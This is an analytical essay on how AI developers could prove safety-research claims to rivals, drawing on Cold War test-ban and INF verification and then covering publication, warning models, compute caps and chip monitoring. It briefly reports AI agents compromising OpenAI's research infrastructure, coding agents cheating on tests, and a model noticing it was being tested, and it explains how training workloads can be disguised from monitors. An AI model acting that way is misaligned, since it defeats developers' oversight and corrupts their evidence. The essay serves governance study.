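The administration had also suggested that the Soviets were cheating. At a meeting in Copenhagen in October 1985, Yevgeny Velikhov, a Soviet physicist who advised Gorbachev, proposed inviting a credible third party to check. He made the proposal to the American physicist Frank von Hippel, who recalls in *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* (2021) that it was remarkable for so secretive a country. In December, Gorbachev offered to admit American inspectors if the United States joined the moratorium. According to *Time*, this persuaded Reagan to reconsider his refusal to discuss a test ban.

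The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private American environmental group, acted first. On 28 May 1986, it agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around each country's main nuclear test site. By late summer, American scientists were running instruments at three places around the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. The next step was to put better instruments in boreholes 300 feet deep. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) said these could detect explosions equivalent to as little as a few tons of TNT, compared with about 15,000 tons for the Hiroshima bomb. The project's first year was to cost the group $2.4 million.

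The stations were a much better signal than the moratorium alone. An honest Soviet government gave up little except some secrecy by accepting them, while a deceptive one would have had to stop secret tests at Semipalatinsk or move them. The other Soviet test site, on the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya, was within range of seismic stations in Norway. Readings from nearby instruments were not enough to tell whether a bomb had caused a tremor near the island on 1 August 1986, but Smith reported in *Geosciences* that data from more distant stations showed it was an earthquake.

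The stations could confirm that nobody was testing, but the Soviet military did not want them to study actual tests. In February 1987, after an American test, the Soviet Union prepared to resume its own and ordered the Americans to switch off their equipment for at least three days, as NZPA-AP reported in *Soviets to resume N-testing*. Physics Today later explained that the agreement had never settled whether the stations could record during tests. The Americans could tell from the order that a test was coming, but with their equipment off, they could not record the details that would have helped them estimate its size.

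As far as anyone has shown, the United States had been wrong to suspect cheating, but proving this did not bring it into the moratorium. Thomas Cochran, who had conceived the project, said in the Los Angeles Times article *Gear Put in Desert to Supply Data to Soviets* that American officials had stopped calling a ban impossible to verify and now argued that they needed tests to keep existing weapons reliable. Cochran had an interest in showing that he had won the verification argument, but the State Department had already said in August 1986 that a moratorium was against American security interests. A rival that calls a claim unproven may have other reasons for rejecting it.

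The NRDC believed its work had more influence on Congress. It credited the stations with helping persuade the House to vote in August 1986 to cut off funds for all but the smallest tests. Negotiators dropped the measure before it became law.

Historians who have studied the archives take Gorbachev's wider aims more seriously than many American officials did. In January 1986 he proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2016) show that one senior official called the plan "largely propaganda", while Reagan welcomed it. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, treat the 1987 missile treaty as the only part of the plan the Soviets saved. Gorbachev may well have wanted both good publicity and disarmament, so evidence that he was courting Western opinion did not show that he was insincere.

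### Measuring explosions and watching a factory

In 1988 the American and Soviet governments carried out the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet specialists measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August, and American specialists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The visitors ran a cable down a hole near the bomb and calculated the size of the explosion from how fast the shock wave crushed the cable. In 1986 the Soviets had not accepted an invitation to watch a demonstration of the same technique.

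The experiment helped with a dispute over a 1974 treaty that limited tests to 150 kilotons. American officials suspected the Soviets of exceeding the limit. But the rock under Kazakhstan carries seismic waves better than the rock under the western United States, so a Soviet explosion could look larger from a distance than it was. Measuring one up close let experts correct their estimates. A government that had been breaking the limit would have been reluctant to give its rival a more accurate way to detect violations.

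Brundage cites the experiment as an inspiration for AI and imagines that militaries might one day test each other's systems. He describes it as a test of whether outsiders could detect underground explosions, but its main purpose was to measure their size. Both sides announced the explosions in advance, so the experiment did not show that anyone could find a secret test.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 went further. It banned a whole class of missiles. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2019) show that the Soviets made most of the proposals for even more intrusive inspections. Each side could station up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants for 13 years. The Americans lived at Votkinsk in Russia and the Soviets at Magna in Utah.

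The Votkinsk factory posed a dual-use problem because it assembled a permitted missile, the SS-25, whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20. American inspectors watched the exits day and night and could check any load big enough to hide an SS-20. They also had imaging equipment to tell the two missiles apart inside a closed canister. They could not roam the factory or find out what its designers were planning, but they did not need to, because to cheat the Soviets would have had to build a second assembly plant and hide it from satellites.

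The assurance ended when the resident inspectors left in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of developing a banned cruise missile and withdrew from the treaty in August 2019.

While American inspectors were living at Votkinsk, Biopreparat was still developing biological weapons. The Soviet government was honest about its missiles while deceiving others about its biological weapons, which supports Yoder's objection to judging a state's aims on one subject by its conduct on another.

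### Where the comparison with AI fails

The inspectors at Votkinsk were looking for an object more than 16 metres long. Biological weapons were harder to find. But a microbe becomes a useful weapon only when someone can produce it in bulk and spread it, so buildings at Berdsk and Omutninsk still showed signs of weapons work after it had supposedly ended.

A developer can switch its automated researchers from safety to capability work while using the same chips, buildings and electricity. The switch might require only new instructions to the agents. The developer's own records would show it, but a deceiver could alter or withhold them. Better models might also reveal the switch eventually, but by then the rival would have lost the chance to respond.

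In *Proving the Negative* (War on the Rocks, August 2026), Daley examines a claim that is easier to check. He imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computing. Such runs leave physical traces, but he still expects three familiar arms control problems to make each other worse.

First, the access inspectors need to verify compliance also exposes secrets. An inspector who checks how a data centre uses its chips may learn how fast a country could mobilise its computing power, or how a leading laboratory trains its models. Pfizer's reaction to the Russian visits shows how strongly a company may resist even when it has nothing illegal to hide.

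Second, technology that improves monitoring can also improve spying. With AI, analysts could combine harmless-looking compliance reports with satellite images, hiring records and power data to work out a developer's schedule. A government also has to consider what future systems might infer from data it hands over today.

Third, politicians decide how much certainty is enough. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on underground tests, and the United States wanted seven. Neither figure came from a technical calculation, and the treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests. Opponents of a ban later pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavern. This was possible, but they could exaggerate how easy it would be.

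Daley argues that these problems form a loop. Fear of spying leads a government to restrict access, which leaves its rival less certain. The rival's sceptics then demand more intrusive checks, which increases the fear of spying. The Trilateral Agreement followed part of this pattern. Kelly found that limits meant to protect legitimate secrets created more suspicion when hosts abused them. But Russia was also hiding a real weapons programme, so the loop does not explain everything that went wrong.

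Daley recommends tools that show whether a state is complying, reveal as little else as possible, and let the inspected state check the data collected. He also wants scientists from both sides to test these tools before governments commit to a position. One precedent is the international Group of Scientific Experts, which developed methods later used to monitor the 1996 nuclear test ban. Its work took two decades, which he considers far too slow for AI. A monitoring system would also have to raise the alarm during a training run, because a state can copy a finished model.

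Daley accepts that the comparison with arms control has a deeper limit. Some nuclear agreements worked partly because both sides accepted that neither could protect itself from the other's weapons. A state that expects AI to give it a decisive lead has little reason to warn its rival. His proposal therefore assumes that both governments already want some restraint.

A safety research claim would be harder to verify than the agreement he imagines, because the rival needs to know what the computing is for as well as how much there is. The Soviet biological programme is the closest precedent, and outsiders confirmed its purpose only with the help of people who had worked in it. Its laboratories and factories employed thousands of people who might one day have talked. If automated agents do most of the research, far fewer people will know enough to expose a lie.

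## What does publishing safety results prove?

The simplest way for an AI company to support a safety research claim is to publish the findings so that a competitor can evaluate them.

A detailed paper shows that somebody did the work. If it describes the method fully, a competitor can repeat the experiment and check the result without trusting the company that published it. If the paper describes a technique for catching deceptive models, and the competitor reproduces the result on its own systems, it has good reason to believe the technique works.

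But the claim covers a whole research effort, and each paper describes only a small part of it. Suppose a company says its $100 million of automated research is all alignment work, but secretly spends 95% of the money on its next model. The other $5 million would pay for about 280 projects as large as Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment, which cost about $18,000 in agent time, while an honest company could pay for about 5,600. Neither would write up everything, so the competitor could not tell them apart by counting papers.

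The company also chooses what to leave out. If it runs 20 tests for deception, and its models pass 12 and fail 8, it can publish only the 12 passes. Every published result would be true and replicable, but readers would think the models much safer than they are.

Selective reporting can make a result hard to interpret even when no one intends to mislead. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) charted how often the company's agents completed research tasks. The Rundown AI pointed out that the charts exclude tasks with an uncertain outcome. If 40 tasks in 100 succeeded, 30 failed and 30 were uncertain, such a chart would show a success rate of 57%, while the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. OpenAI disclosed the exclusion, but readers would need the number of uncertain tasks to correct for it.

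A paper also doesn't show what else a company does with its methods, which may include automated researchers that could just as well do capability work.

### Why a deceiver can publish cheaply

Capability work produces safety results as by-products. A company that sells coding agents has to find out why they sometimes cheat on tests, because customers want code that works. It also has to look for jailbreaks before release and watch for agents that damage its own computers. A deceiver therefore already has real findings to publish, and only has to write them up and accept whatever its competitors learn from them.

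A steady stream of safety papers is weak evidence that a company is honest if deceptive companies publish almost as often. Suppose 95% of honest companies and 90% of deceptive ones publish a steady stream. A competitor who starts with a 0.30 probability that a company is honest should then raise it only to 0.31 after seeing the papers. Silence would lower it to 0.18, so an honest company has to keep publishing even though doing so earns it almost no extra trust.

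Some publications would hurt a deceiver more than an honest company. A deceiver wants competitors to underestimate its progress, so figures that reveal its speed could persuade them not to slow down, which was the purpose of the lie. Releasing a useful training method would also hurt it, because if the method saves a competitor three months, the lead the deceiver hoped to gain shrinks by three months. An honest company might lose only some sales. But a deceiver can release a method it has already replaced, and the competitor can't easily tell how old the method is.

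Damage to reputation is harder to interpret. OpenAI reported in September that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure in July. It shut down part of its training system and paused reinforcement learning (training with rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. In August it placed further restrictions on its Astra model. Over the following week, the share of its GPUs working on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of that fall. By publishing these figures, OpenAI admitted that its new controls had mostly moved computing to other models. A competitor could also calculate from them that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the GPUs in the workloads OpenAI analysed.

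Publishing a bad safety result would embarrass both an honest company and a deceptive one. It helps a rival tell them apart only if the deceptive company has more to lose, for example because the result would lead regulators to work that company is hiding.

### OpenAI's November disclosures

Two OpenAI posts from November 2026 show how hard it is to tell whether a disclosure goes against the sender's interest. The first, published on 18 November, was a second instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier". According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

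The unflattering failures don't necessarily make the post more credible, because which figures hurt OpenAI depends on who is reading. Investors would rather see the successes, while a competitor deciding whether to slow down would find the failures reassuring. A deceiver that wanted to look slow would gladly publish them. For a safety research claim, the rapid progress is therefore the more damaging admission. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026) reports that the 46% was up from 23% in March.

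The second post, on 22 November, gave OpenAI's record of pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI used a measure called log-perplexity, which Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. It is the average, over all tokens (words or pieces of words), of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A lower score is better. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, which is what a model would score if it gave every correct token a probability of 40%. OpenAI's models began to produce a run of original results in mathematics at a score of around 0.76, which corresponds to 47%.

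Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The data cover 13 models tested on code from OpenAI's codebase. The score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, acknowledged that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but judged shared safety measures more urgent. A company trying to hide its speed would not want competitors to have that picture. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked OpenAI for publishing despite the real disadvantage to itself.

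A competitor could also see the post as an advertisement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promoted it as the most important thing the company had published in a while, and a steep improvement attracts investors and staff. Rosenstock notes that the same public signal can mean different things to different audiences. Huxiu (虎嗅网) told its Chinese readers in a headline that humanity did not have much time left.

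The timing fits this reading. As thezvi points out, OpenAI's pretraining score hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. If OpenAI had published the same chart at the end of 2025, competitors would have learned that this part of its work had stalled. OpenAI published it only once the line was falling steeply. It had also called for restraint at such a moment before. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that Pachocki asked companies to slow down at the same time as the September post appeared. An honest developer alarmed by its own progress would do this, but so would a leader that wanted its competitors to stop while it was ahead.

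OpenAI also withheld some of the most valuable information. Raschka wanted to see the scores plotted against training compute, which would help a competitor judge whether the gains came from larger training runs or better methods. Nobody outside the company can repeat the measurements on its private code.

The post also proposed that developers agree not to pass certain limits, based partly on log-perplexity, until they can monitor their models better. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objected that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word, which lowers their score per token. Comparing the scores directly would therefore make Anthropic look closer to any limit than OpenAI. OpenAI staff quickly replied that they were not making a specific proposal and that adjusting for the difference would not be hard.

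Anthropic's response suggests that one disclosure can prompt another. On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve "in kind" in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. But 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) presented this mainly as exposing three very powerful unreleased models, the latest well ahead of anything Anthropic was selling. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that the two companies' curves can be compared only by shape, because each company uses its own data and units.

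A company that wanted its progress to look slow could also publish a misleading loss figure. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) summarises Kaplan's argument that a developer could make its loss look worse at almost no cost without weakening the model. Loss also doesn't reflect what models learn in later training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of general ability.

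On balance, the November posts are fairly good evidence that OpenAI was not trying to hide how fast it was moving, but almost no evidence about how much of its research serves safety.

### When a true warning speeds up the rival

A competitor may fully believe a safety publication and still speed up in response. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models this with two laboratories. The first has found proof that its model has a dangerous capability and can publish a warning or stay silent. Outsiders can check the proof and use the warning to protect themselves. The second laboratory then either keeps to its planned schedule or speeds up, which Ding calls pursuit.

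The first laboratory's warning proves the danger without stating how advanced its research is. But advanced projects find dangers more often, so a warning suggests progress. The second laboratory has more to gain from hurrying if it is behind but can still catch up.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in this example |
|---|---|---|
| q | Probability that a laboratory with proof of danger is advanced | 0.6 |
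| u | Belief that the sender is advanced above which the rival prefers to speed up | 0.5 |
| K_H | The sender's loss from pursuit if it is advanced | 2 |
| K_L | The sender's loss from pursuit if it is less advanced | 1 |
| b | The sender's reward for warning, including better protection and any outside payment | 2, then 3 |
| k | The sender's cost of preparing the warning, equally likely to be anything from 0 to C | Varies |
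| C | The highest possible cost of a warning | 6 |
| x | Probability that a warning triggers pursuit | To be found |

The threshold u depends on the rival's possible losses and gains. Suppose that by speeding up, the rival loses 5 either way, including the added risk of an accident, and gains 10 if the sender is advanced and nothing otherwise. Speeding up is then worthwhile if the probability that the sender is advanced is above 5/10, or 0.5.

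A sender warns if its reward covers both the cost of the warning and the expected loss from pursuit. Because every cost from 0 to 6 is equally likely, the two kinds of sender warn with probabilities

$$z_H = \frac{b - K_H x}{C} \quad \text{and} \quad z_L = \frac{b - K_L x}{C}$$

The rival knows this and adjusts its belief. After a warning, it thinks the sender is advanced with probability

$$m = \frac{q z_H}{q z_H + (1-q) z_L}$$

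Start with a reward of 2. If the rival never sped up after warnings, both kinds of sender would warn equally often. The rival's belief after a warning would then be 0.6, which is above its threshold, so it would want to speed up. But if it always sped up, an advanced sender would lose 2 from pursuit, which cancels its whole reward, so only less advanced laboratories would warn. The rival would then have no reason to hurry. The only stable outcome is for it to speed up just often enough to bring its belief to 0.5, where it is indifferent. Setting m equal to u gives

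$$x = \frac{(q-u)\,b}{q(1-u)K_H - u(1-q)K_L} = \frac{0.1\,b}{0.6 - 0.2} = \frac{b}{4}$$

Pursuit becomes certain once the reward reaches 4. Raising the reward from 2 to 3 has these effects:

| | Reward of 2 | Reward of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that warn | 16.7% | 25% |
| Less advanced laboratories that warn | 25% | 37.5% |
| The rival's belief that a sender is advanced | 0.5 | 0.5 |
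| Chance that a warning triggers pursuit | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Chance that a dangerous finding leads to pursuit | 10% | 22.5% |

The higher reward tempts more of the advanced laboratories to warn. The rival responds by speeding up more often, which deters just enough of them to keep its belief at 0.5. A regulator that paid for warnings would see more of them, all accurate, from the same mix of laboratories as before. It could easily miss that a dangerous finding had become more than twice as likely to lead to pursuit.

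Ding finds that if a laboratory's only reward is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too, voluntary warnings make accidents less likely overall, because the laboratory would not otherwise accept the drawbacks of warning. Outside rewards remove that guarantee. In Ding's numerical example, a warning cuts the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points through better protection, but pursuit, if it follows, adds 4. On average, a warning lowers the risk by 1 point when the reward is 2 and does not change it when the reward is 3.

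In this example, compulsory publication would make pursuit certain because advanced laboratories could no longer stay silent. The rival's belief after a report would then be 0.6, above its threshold for pursuit.

The result depends on several assumptions. If the rival could not catch up with an advanced laboratory, news of progress would discourage it. And if there were many rivals with different costs, their beliefs would rise somewhat with the reward. Real cases are also hard to interpret. Ding notes that it is impossible to tell from public records whether Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 changed OpenAI's release schedule. But OpenAI has said it started work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

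The rival in Ding's account always believes the warning. Proof of honest safety work can therefore fail to reassure a competitor who also takes it as a sign that the sender is ahead.

### Warning defenders in confidence

The sender might instead tell only the people who can fix the danger, in a confidential report that its rival never sees. In Ding's model, this report reaches fewer defenders, so the sender's reward is lower. Suppose a public warning is worth 3 to the sender and a confidential one 2.5. An advanced laboratory that chooses confidentiality gives up 0.5 but avoids an expected loss of 2x from pursuit, so it is indifferent between the two when x is 0.25.

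The probability that the rival speeds up after a public warning therefore drops from 0.75 to 0.25. If it were higher, every advanced laboratory would report in confidence, and the rival would have no reason to speed up after a public warning. If it were lower, every advanced laboratory would warn in public, and the rival would want to speed up after every warning. The rival's belief after a public warning remains 0.5.

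The proportion of advanced laboratories that report also rises, from 25% to about 42%, with roughly a quarter of them choosing the confidential channel. Among less advanced laboratories, it rises from 37.5% to about 46%, and all of their reports are public. The example also has a second possible outcome, in which every report is confidential and the rival keeps to its schedule.

The confidential channel also makes outside payments safer. If both kinds of report earn the same payment, raising that payment leaves the gap between their rewards at 0.5, so pursuit stays at 0.25.

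### When the rival suspects exaggeration

Outsiders can rarely check a warning about a future danger as fully as Ding assumes. Competitors may suspect that the sender is exaggerating the risk to slow them down. Altman, for example, called Anthropic's presentation of Mythos Preview "fear-based marketing".

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, deals with this suspicion. In the model, two laboratories each have a private system that warns them of danger. Each laboratory decides whether to carry out a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

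Laboratories can fall into a "hysteresis trap", in which they set too high a risk threshold for acting because they fear losing their place in the race. Even strong warnings then fail to produce joint action. A laboratory can also undermine trust in shared evidence by disclosing selectively to make a danger look worse.

Exaggeration can lead a competitor to ignore a true warning. Suppose a competitor will pause if it thinks the risk of a serious accident is at least 10%. The sender's tests are equally likely to show a risk of 4% or 12%, and a sender that finds 4% reports 12% half the time. Only two-thirds of reports of 12% are then true, so the competitor estimates the risk at about 9.3% and doesn't pause, even when the sender really has found a risk of 12%.

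The ICML model implies that a warning is most credible when the receiver is close to verifying the evidence for itself. Ding's result makes this a problem, because a competitor that can nearly reproduce a dangerous finding is probably also close enough to catch up with the sender, and so may have the most to gain from racing.

### Replication, full release and confidential sharing

Independent replication would be most useful if outsiders could choose which tests to repeat. In the earlier example, the company published 12 passes and hid 8 failures. Outsiders who repeated only the published tests would find nothing wrong. If they instead picked five at random from the full list of 20, they would find at least one failure about 95% of the time.

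A rival would also need to check how the company produced its figures. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) describe a capable model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite because it gives no probability to a letter that appears in the test. They expect subtler tricks, so they want technical auditors to read a company's training data and algorithms, and perhaps train its models further to bring out hidden abilities. They also think a third party could fairly easily create one dataset for testing every company's models, which would remove the problem of private data and units.

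A full release of code, data and experiment logs, including failures, would make selective reporting harder. Companies could also register experiments before running them, so that others would notice if the results never appeared. Registration would make it harder for a deceptive company to pass off capability work as safety work within the registered programme, but the company could leave other work unregistered. Even an honest company has reason to hesitate over a full release, because every competitor would get its methods, including any that improve capability.

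Confidential sharing avoids much of that cost. Ding cites a 2024 proposal by O'Brien and colleagues for institutions that would coordinate confidential disclosures between AI developers. Ding also suggests comparing companies' voluntary warnings with complete logs of their safety tests, which the companies would have to share confidentially with an oversight body or outside evaluator.

The oversight body would have to publish some of its conclusions, because a competitor can't be reassured by a report it never sees. The body could confirm, for example, that a company had published all its failed tests, without revealing how advanced its models were. The competitor would then know that the company had not picked only its best results, but it would still need to know how much computing power the company was using for everything else.

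## Can a limit on compute reassure a rival?

A company that cannot prove its researchers' aims can still promise to limit the computing power they use. Advanced chips are expensive, use a lot of electricity and come from very few factories, so a rival should find it easier to count chips than to judge motives. But a company or state could make three different promises about its compute, and a deceiver would lose much more by making some of them than others.

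| Promise | What a deceiver would lose | What the rival would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| No training run above a set size | Its largest runs, but not its experiments or its search for better methods | That no group of chips worked on one model for long enough to pass the limit |
| No more than a set amount of capability-relevant compute | Some of everything, including large runs, experiments and automated researchers | The total number of chips, and also their purpose if the cap exempts safety work |
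| At least a set share of compute for safety research | Almost nothing, if it can relabel capability work | The purpose of every run, and the total |

Capability-relevant compute is computing power that a sender uses, or could use, to make models more capable. Whether a cap covers actual or potential use matters a great deal. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips and says that 50,000 do capability work, 30,000 do safety research and 20,000 serve customers. If it caps only the chips it uses for capability work, at 50,000, a deceiver can secretly move the 30,000 "safety" chips to capability work and have 80,000 doing it. If the cap covers every chip that could do capability work, the rival only has to check that the company has no more than 50,000 of them. The company then has to give up half its chips whether or not it is honest, and an honest company may have to cut its safety research to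 comply.

A minimum share of compute for safety does not limit capability work. If a company with 100,000 chips gives 20% of them to safety and then triples its total while keeping that share, the chips left for everything else rise from 80,000 to 240,000.

### Why a cap on run size has weakened

Lawmakers have often used the size of a training run to decide which models to regulate. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations), according to 机器之心. A sender could promise never to exceed that threshold in a training run.

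A promise to limit compute might constrain a developer very little. In December 2026, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that better algorithms had accounted for most of the growth in capability over the past few years. He thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in any one run, even if it did not limit the speed of its research.

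A deceiver in that position could accept a cap of 10²⁶ and give up nothing, while an honest competitor with less efficient methods would have to give up its best model. A costly signal should be harder for the deceiver to send than for the honest competitor.

Kaplan said "most," however, so there may be exceptions. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) worried that the news undermined most proposals for international agreements that rely on checking compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's strongest models may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations. He guessed that Fable 5.0 used about three times that many, and that this year's better methods would cut the number to roughly 10²⁶ for an equivalent model. If he is right, the cap still excludes the strongest models, but it may soon stop doing so.

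IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) summarises an argument by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs alone can miss capable models. He said that an incident involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face had already escaped regulation for this reason. Since June, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most others, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. He also accepted that disclosing its training compute puts Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage. Asking for a rule that hurts you most is a better signal than asking for one that hurts your competitors, but this rule would bring more models under regulation without stopping anyone from training them.

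*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates the trend by comparing many models on a common scale of capability. According to Epoch AI's summary of the work, developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. At that rate, after two years a run at a fixed cap would achieve what would have taken 36 (6 × 6) times as much compute at the start. Researchers call this larger figure effective compute.

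| Years after the cap begins | Effective compute of a run at the cap | Cap that would keep effective compute constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 6 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 36 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 216 | 4.6 × 10²³ |

On these figures, lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ would offset only about 15 months of progress.

The calculation assumes that the sixfold yearly pace continues. At threefold a year, the gain after two years would be 9-fold, and at tenfold it would be 100-fold. The calculation also assumes that new methods work as well at the capped scale as they do in the increasingly large runs from which Ho and colleagues estimated the trend. The second assumption is doubtful because many improvements help more as training grows. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers, in which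 one technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and 4 times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. A cap that kept every run at the same size would lose some of those gains, so 36 may be too high. It could instead be too low if automated researchers find improvements faster than people did. The figure also describes general capability, while a rival may mostly fear one ability, such as hacking, that improves at a different rate.

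A cap on the size of training runs also has to count every stage of training. Kaplan warns that if developers limited only pretraining, they would tend to train smaller models with much more reinforcement learning. But even a cap that counts every stage leaves a developer free to run thousands of small experiments, which is how it finds better algorithms. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A cap on total compute would therefore constrain a deceptive developer long after a cap on single runs had stopped doing so.

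### Twenty per cent of what?

The best-known promise about safety compute set a minimum share. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, to a new "superalignment" team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team was to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. Fortune reported, citing people who knew the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and never came close to giving it 20%. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes more generally that leading AI companies have in some cases fallen short of their commitments to invest in safety.

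Even if OpenAI had kept its pledge, a rival could have learned little from it. The pledge covered a fifth of the compute the company had secured by mid-2023, so the amount would not grow with the company. If OpenAI's compute later increased fivefold, the same chips would make up 4% of the total. Because the pledge had no yearly schedule, OpenAI could have put off using most of the compute until 2027 without clearly breaking it, and no outsider was measuring how much it used. A deceptive company could have made this pledge as easily as an honest one. OpenAI's more recent figure, the 20% computing overhead for safety monitoring, measures something different, because a company that runs large numbers of agents needs to monitor them whatever it is building.

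Anthropic has tried publishing measurements instead of a pledge. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) set out three: how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it allocates compute. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the third shows how compute is split between AI research and development and safety research, and the first figures cover 13 to 20 July 2026. Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs much less compute than frontier training, so the share of compute it receives does not directly show how much effort the company puts into it.

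That caution is fair, and it also makes the share a poor signal. A company with a small share may be doing excellent safety work that needs little compute, while a large share may only mean that someone has labelled a large run as safety research. A developer that spends ten weeks of the year on a huge training run could also choose to report on any of the other 42. Anthropic says it expects the numbers to change if developers coordinate to slow down, and it plans to let outside evaluators monitor them, which would at least stop a company from picking its own week.

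Evaluators would still have to decide which runs count as safety research, and honest people could disagree widely. For example, 机器之心 reports that Kaplan published scores for four recent Claude models on an automated test for misaligned behaviour. Lower scores are better, and they fell as the underlying models grew stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. He calls the result preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested. But a developer that believed it could sincerely describe a bigger pretraining run as a way to make its models safer.

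Suppose 10% of a company's compute goes to work that everyone would call safety research, 60% to work that nobody would, and 30% to work that people could reasonably classify either way. The company could report any share from 10% to 40% without lying outright. A rival would do better to ask for a list of the runs in the disputed 30% than for the percentage.

### Counting chips and reading meters

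A rival has to check whether a sender's declared uses of compute are what the sender says they are, and whether there are any undeclared uses. Baker and colleagues treat these as separate questions. The first, which concerns known data centres, is easier to answer.

A rival can answer some questions by counting chips, without knowing what the chips are doing. An H100, an Nvidia chip that researchers often use as a unit of measurement, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Ten thousand of them would need at least 116 days to complete 10²⁶ operations, even at constant full speed. If a rival knows that a site has had 10,000 H100s for only three months, it knows that the site has not exceeded the cap.

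*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling chips by how close they are to being usable. Four of the monitoring methods are most relevant to a promise to limit compute.

| Method | Ansari's rating, April 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Billing and usage records that cloud providers already keep | Deployable now | Omits chips a developer owns, and nobody adds up its use across providers |
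| Power monitoring | Deployable now for rough estimates; near-term for identifying AI work | Climate models and other heavy computing can look similar |
| Classifying workloads from signals such as power and network traffic | Deployable now with cooperative operators; near-term against evasion | An operator can disguise the work |
| Counters on the chip that record its operations | Needs research and development | Existing counters are not tamper-resistant |

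The billing records would suit two companies that rent from the same few cloud providers and can hire an auditor. States need checks that work against a determined cheat, and Ansari finds that the methods they need most are the least mature. On-chip counters could take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

Ansari also noted that nobody had systematically tested workload classifiers against deliberate evasion, but several studies have since done so. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, published in June 2026, used readings that chips already report, and 59 of its 93 training workloads were disguised. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of a single chip and recorded the current ten million times a second. His classifier distinguished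 training from inference and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. When he disguised training as inference in four ways, a hardened version of the classifier caught at least 99% of cases for three of them.

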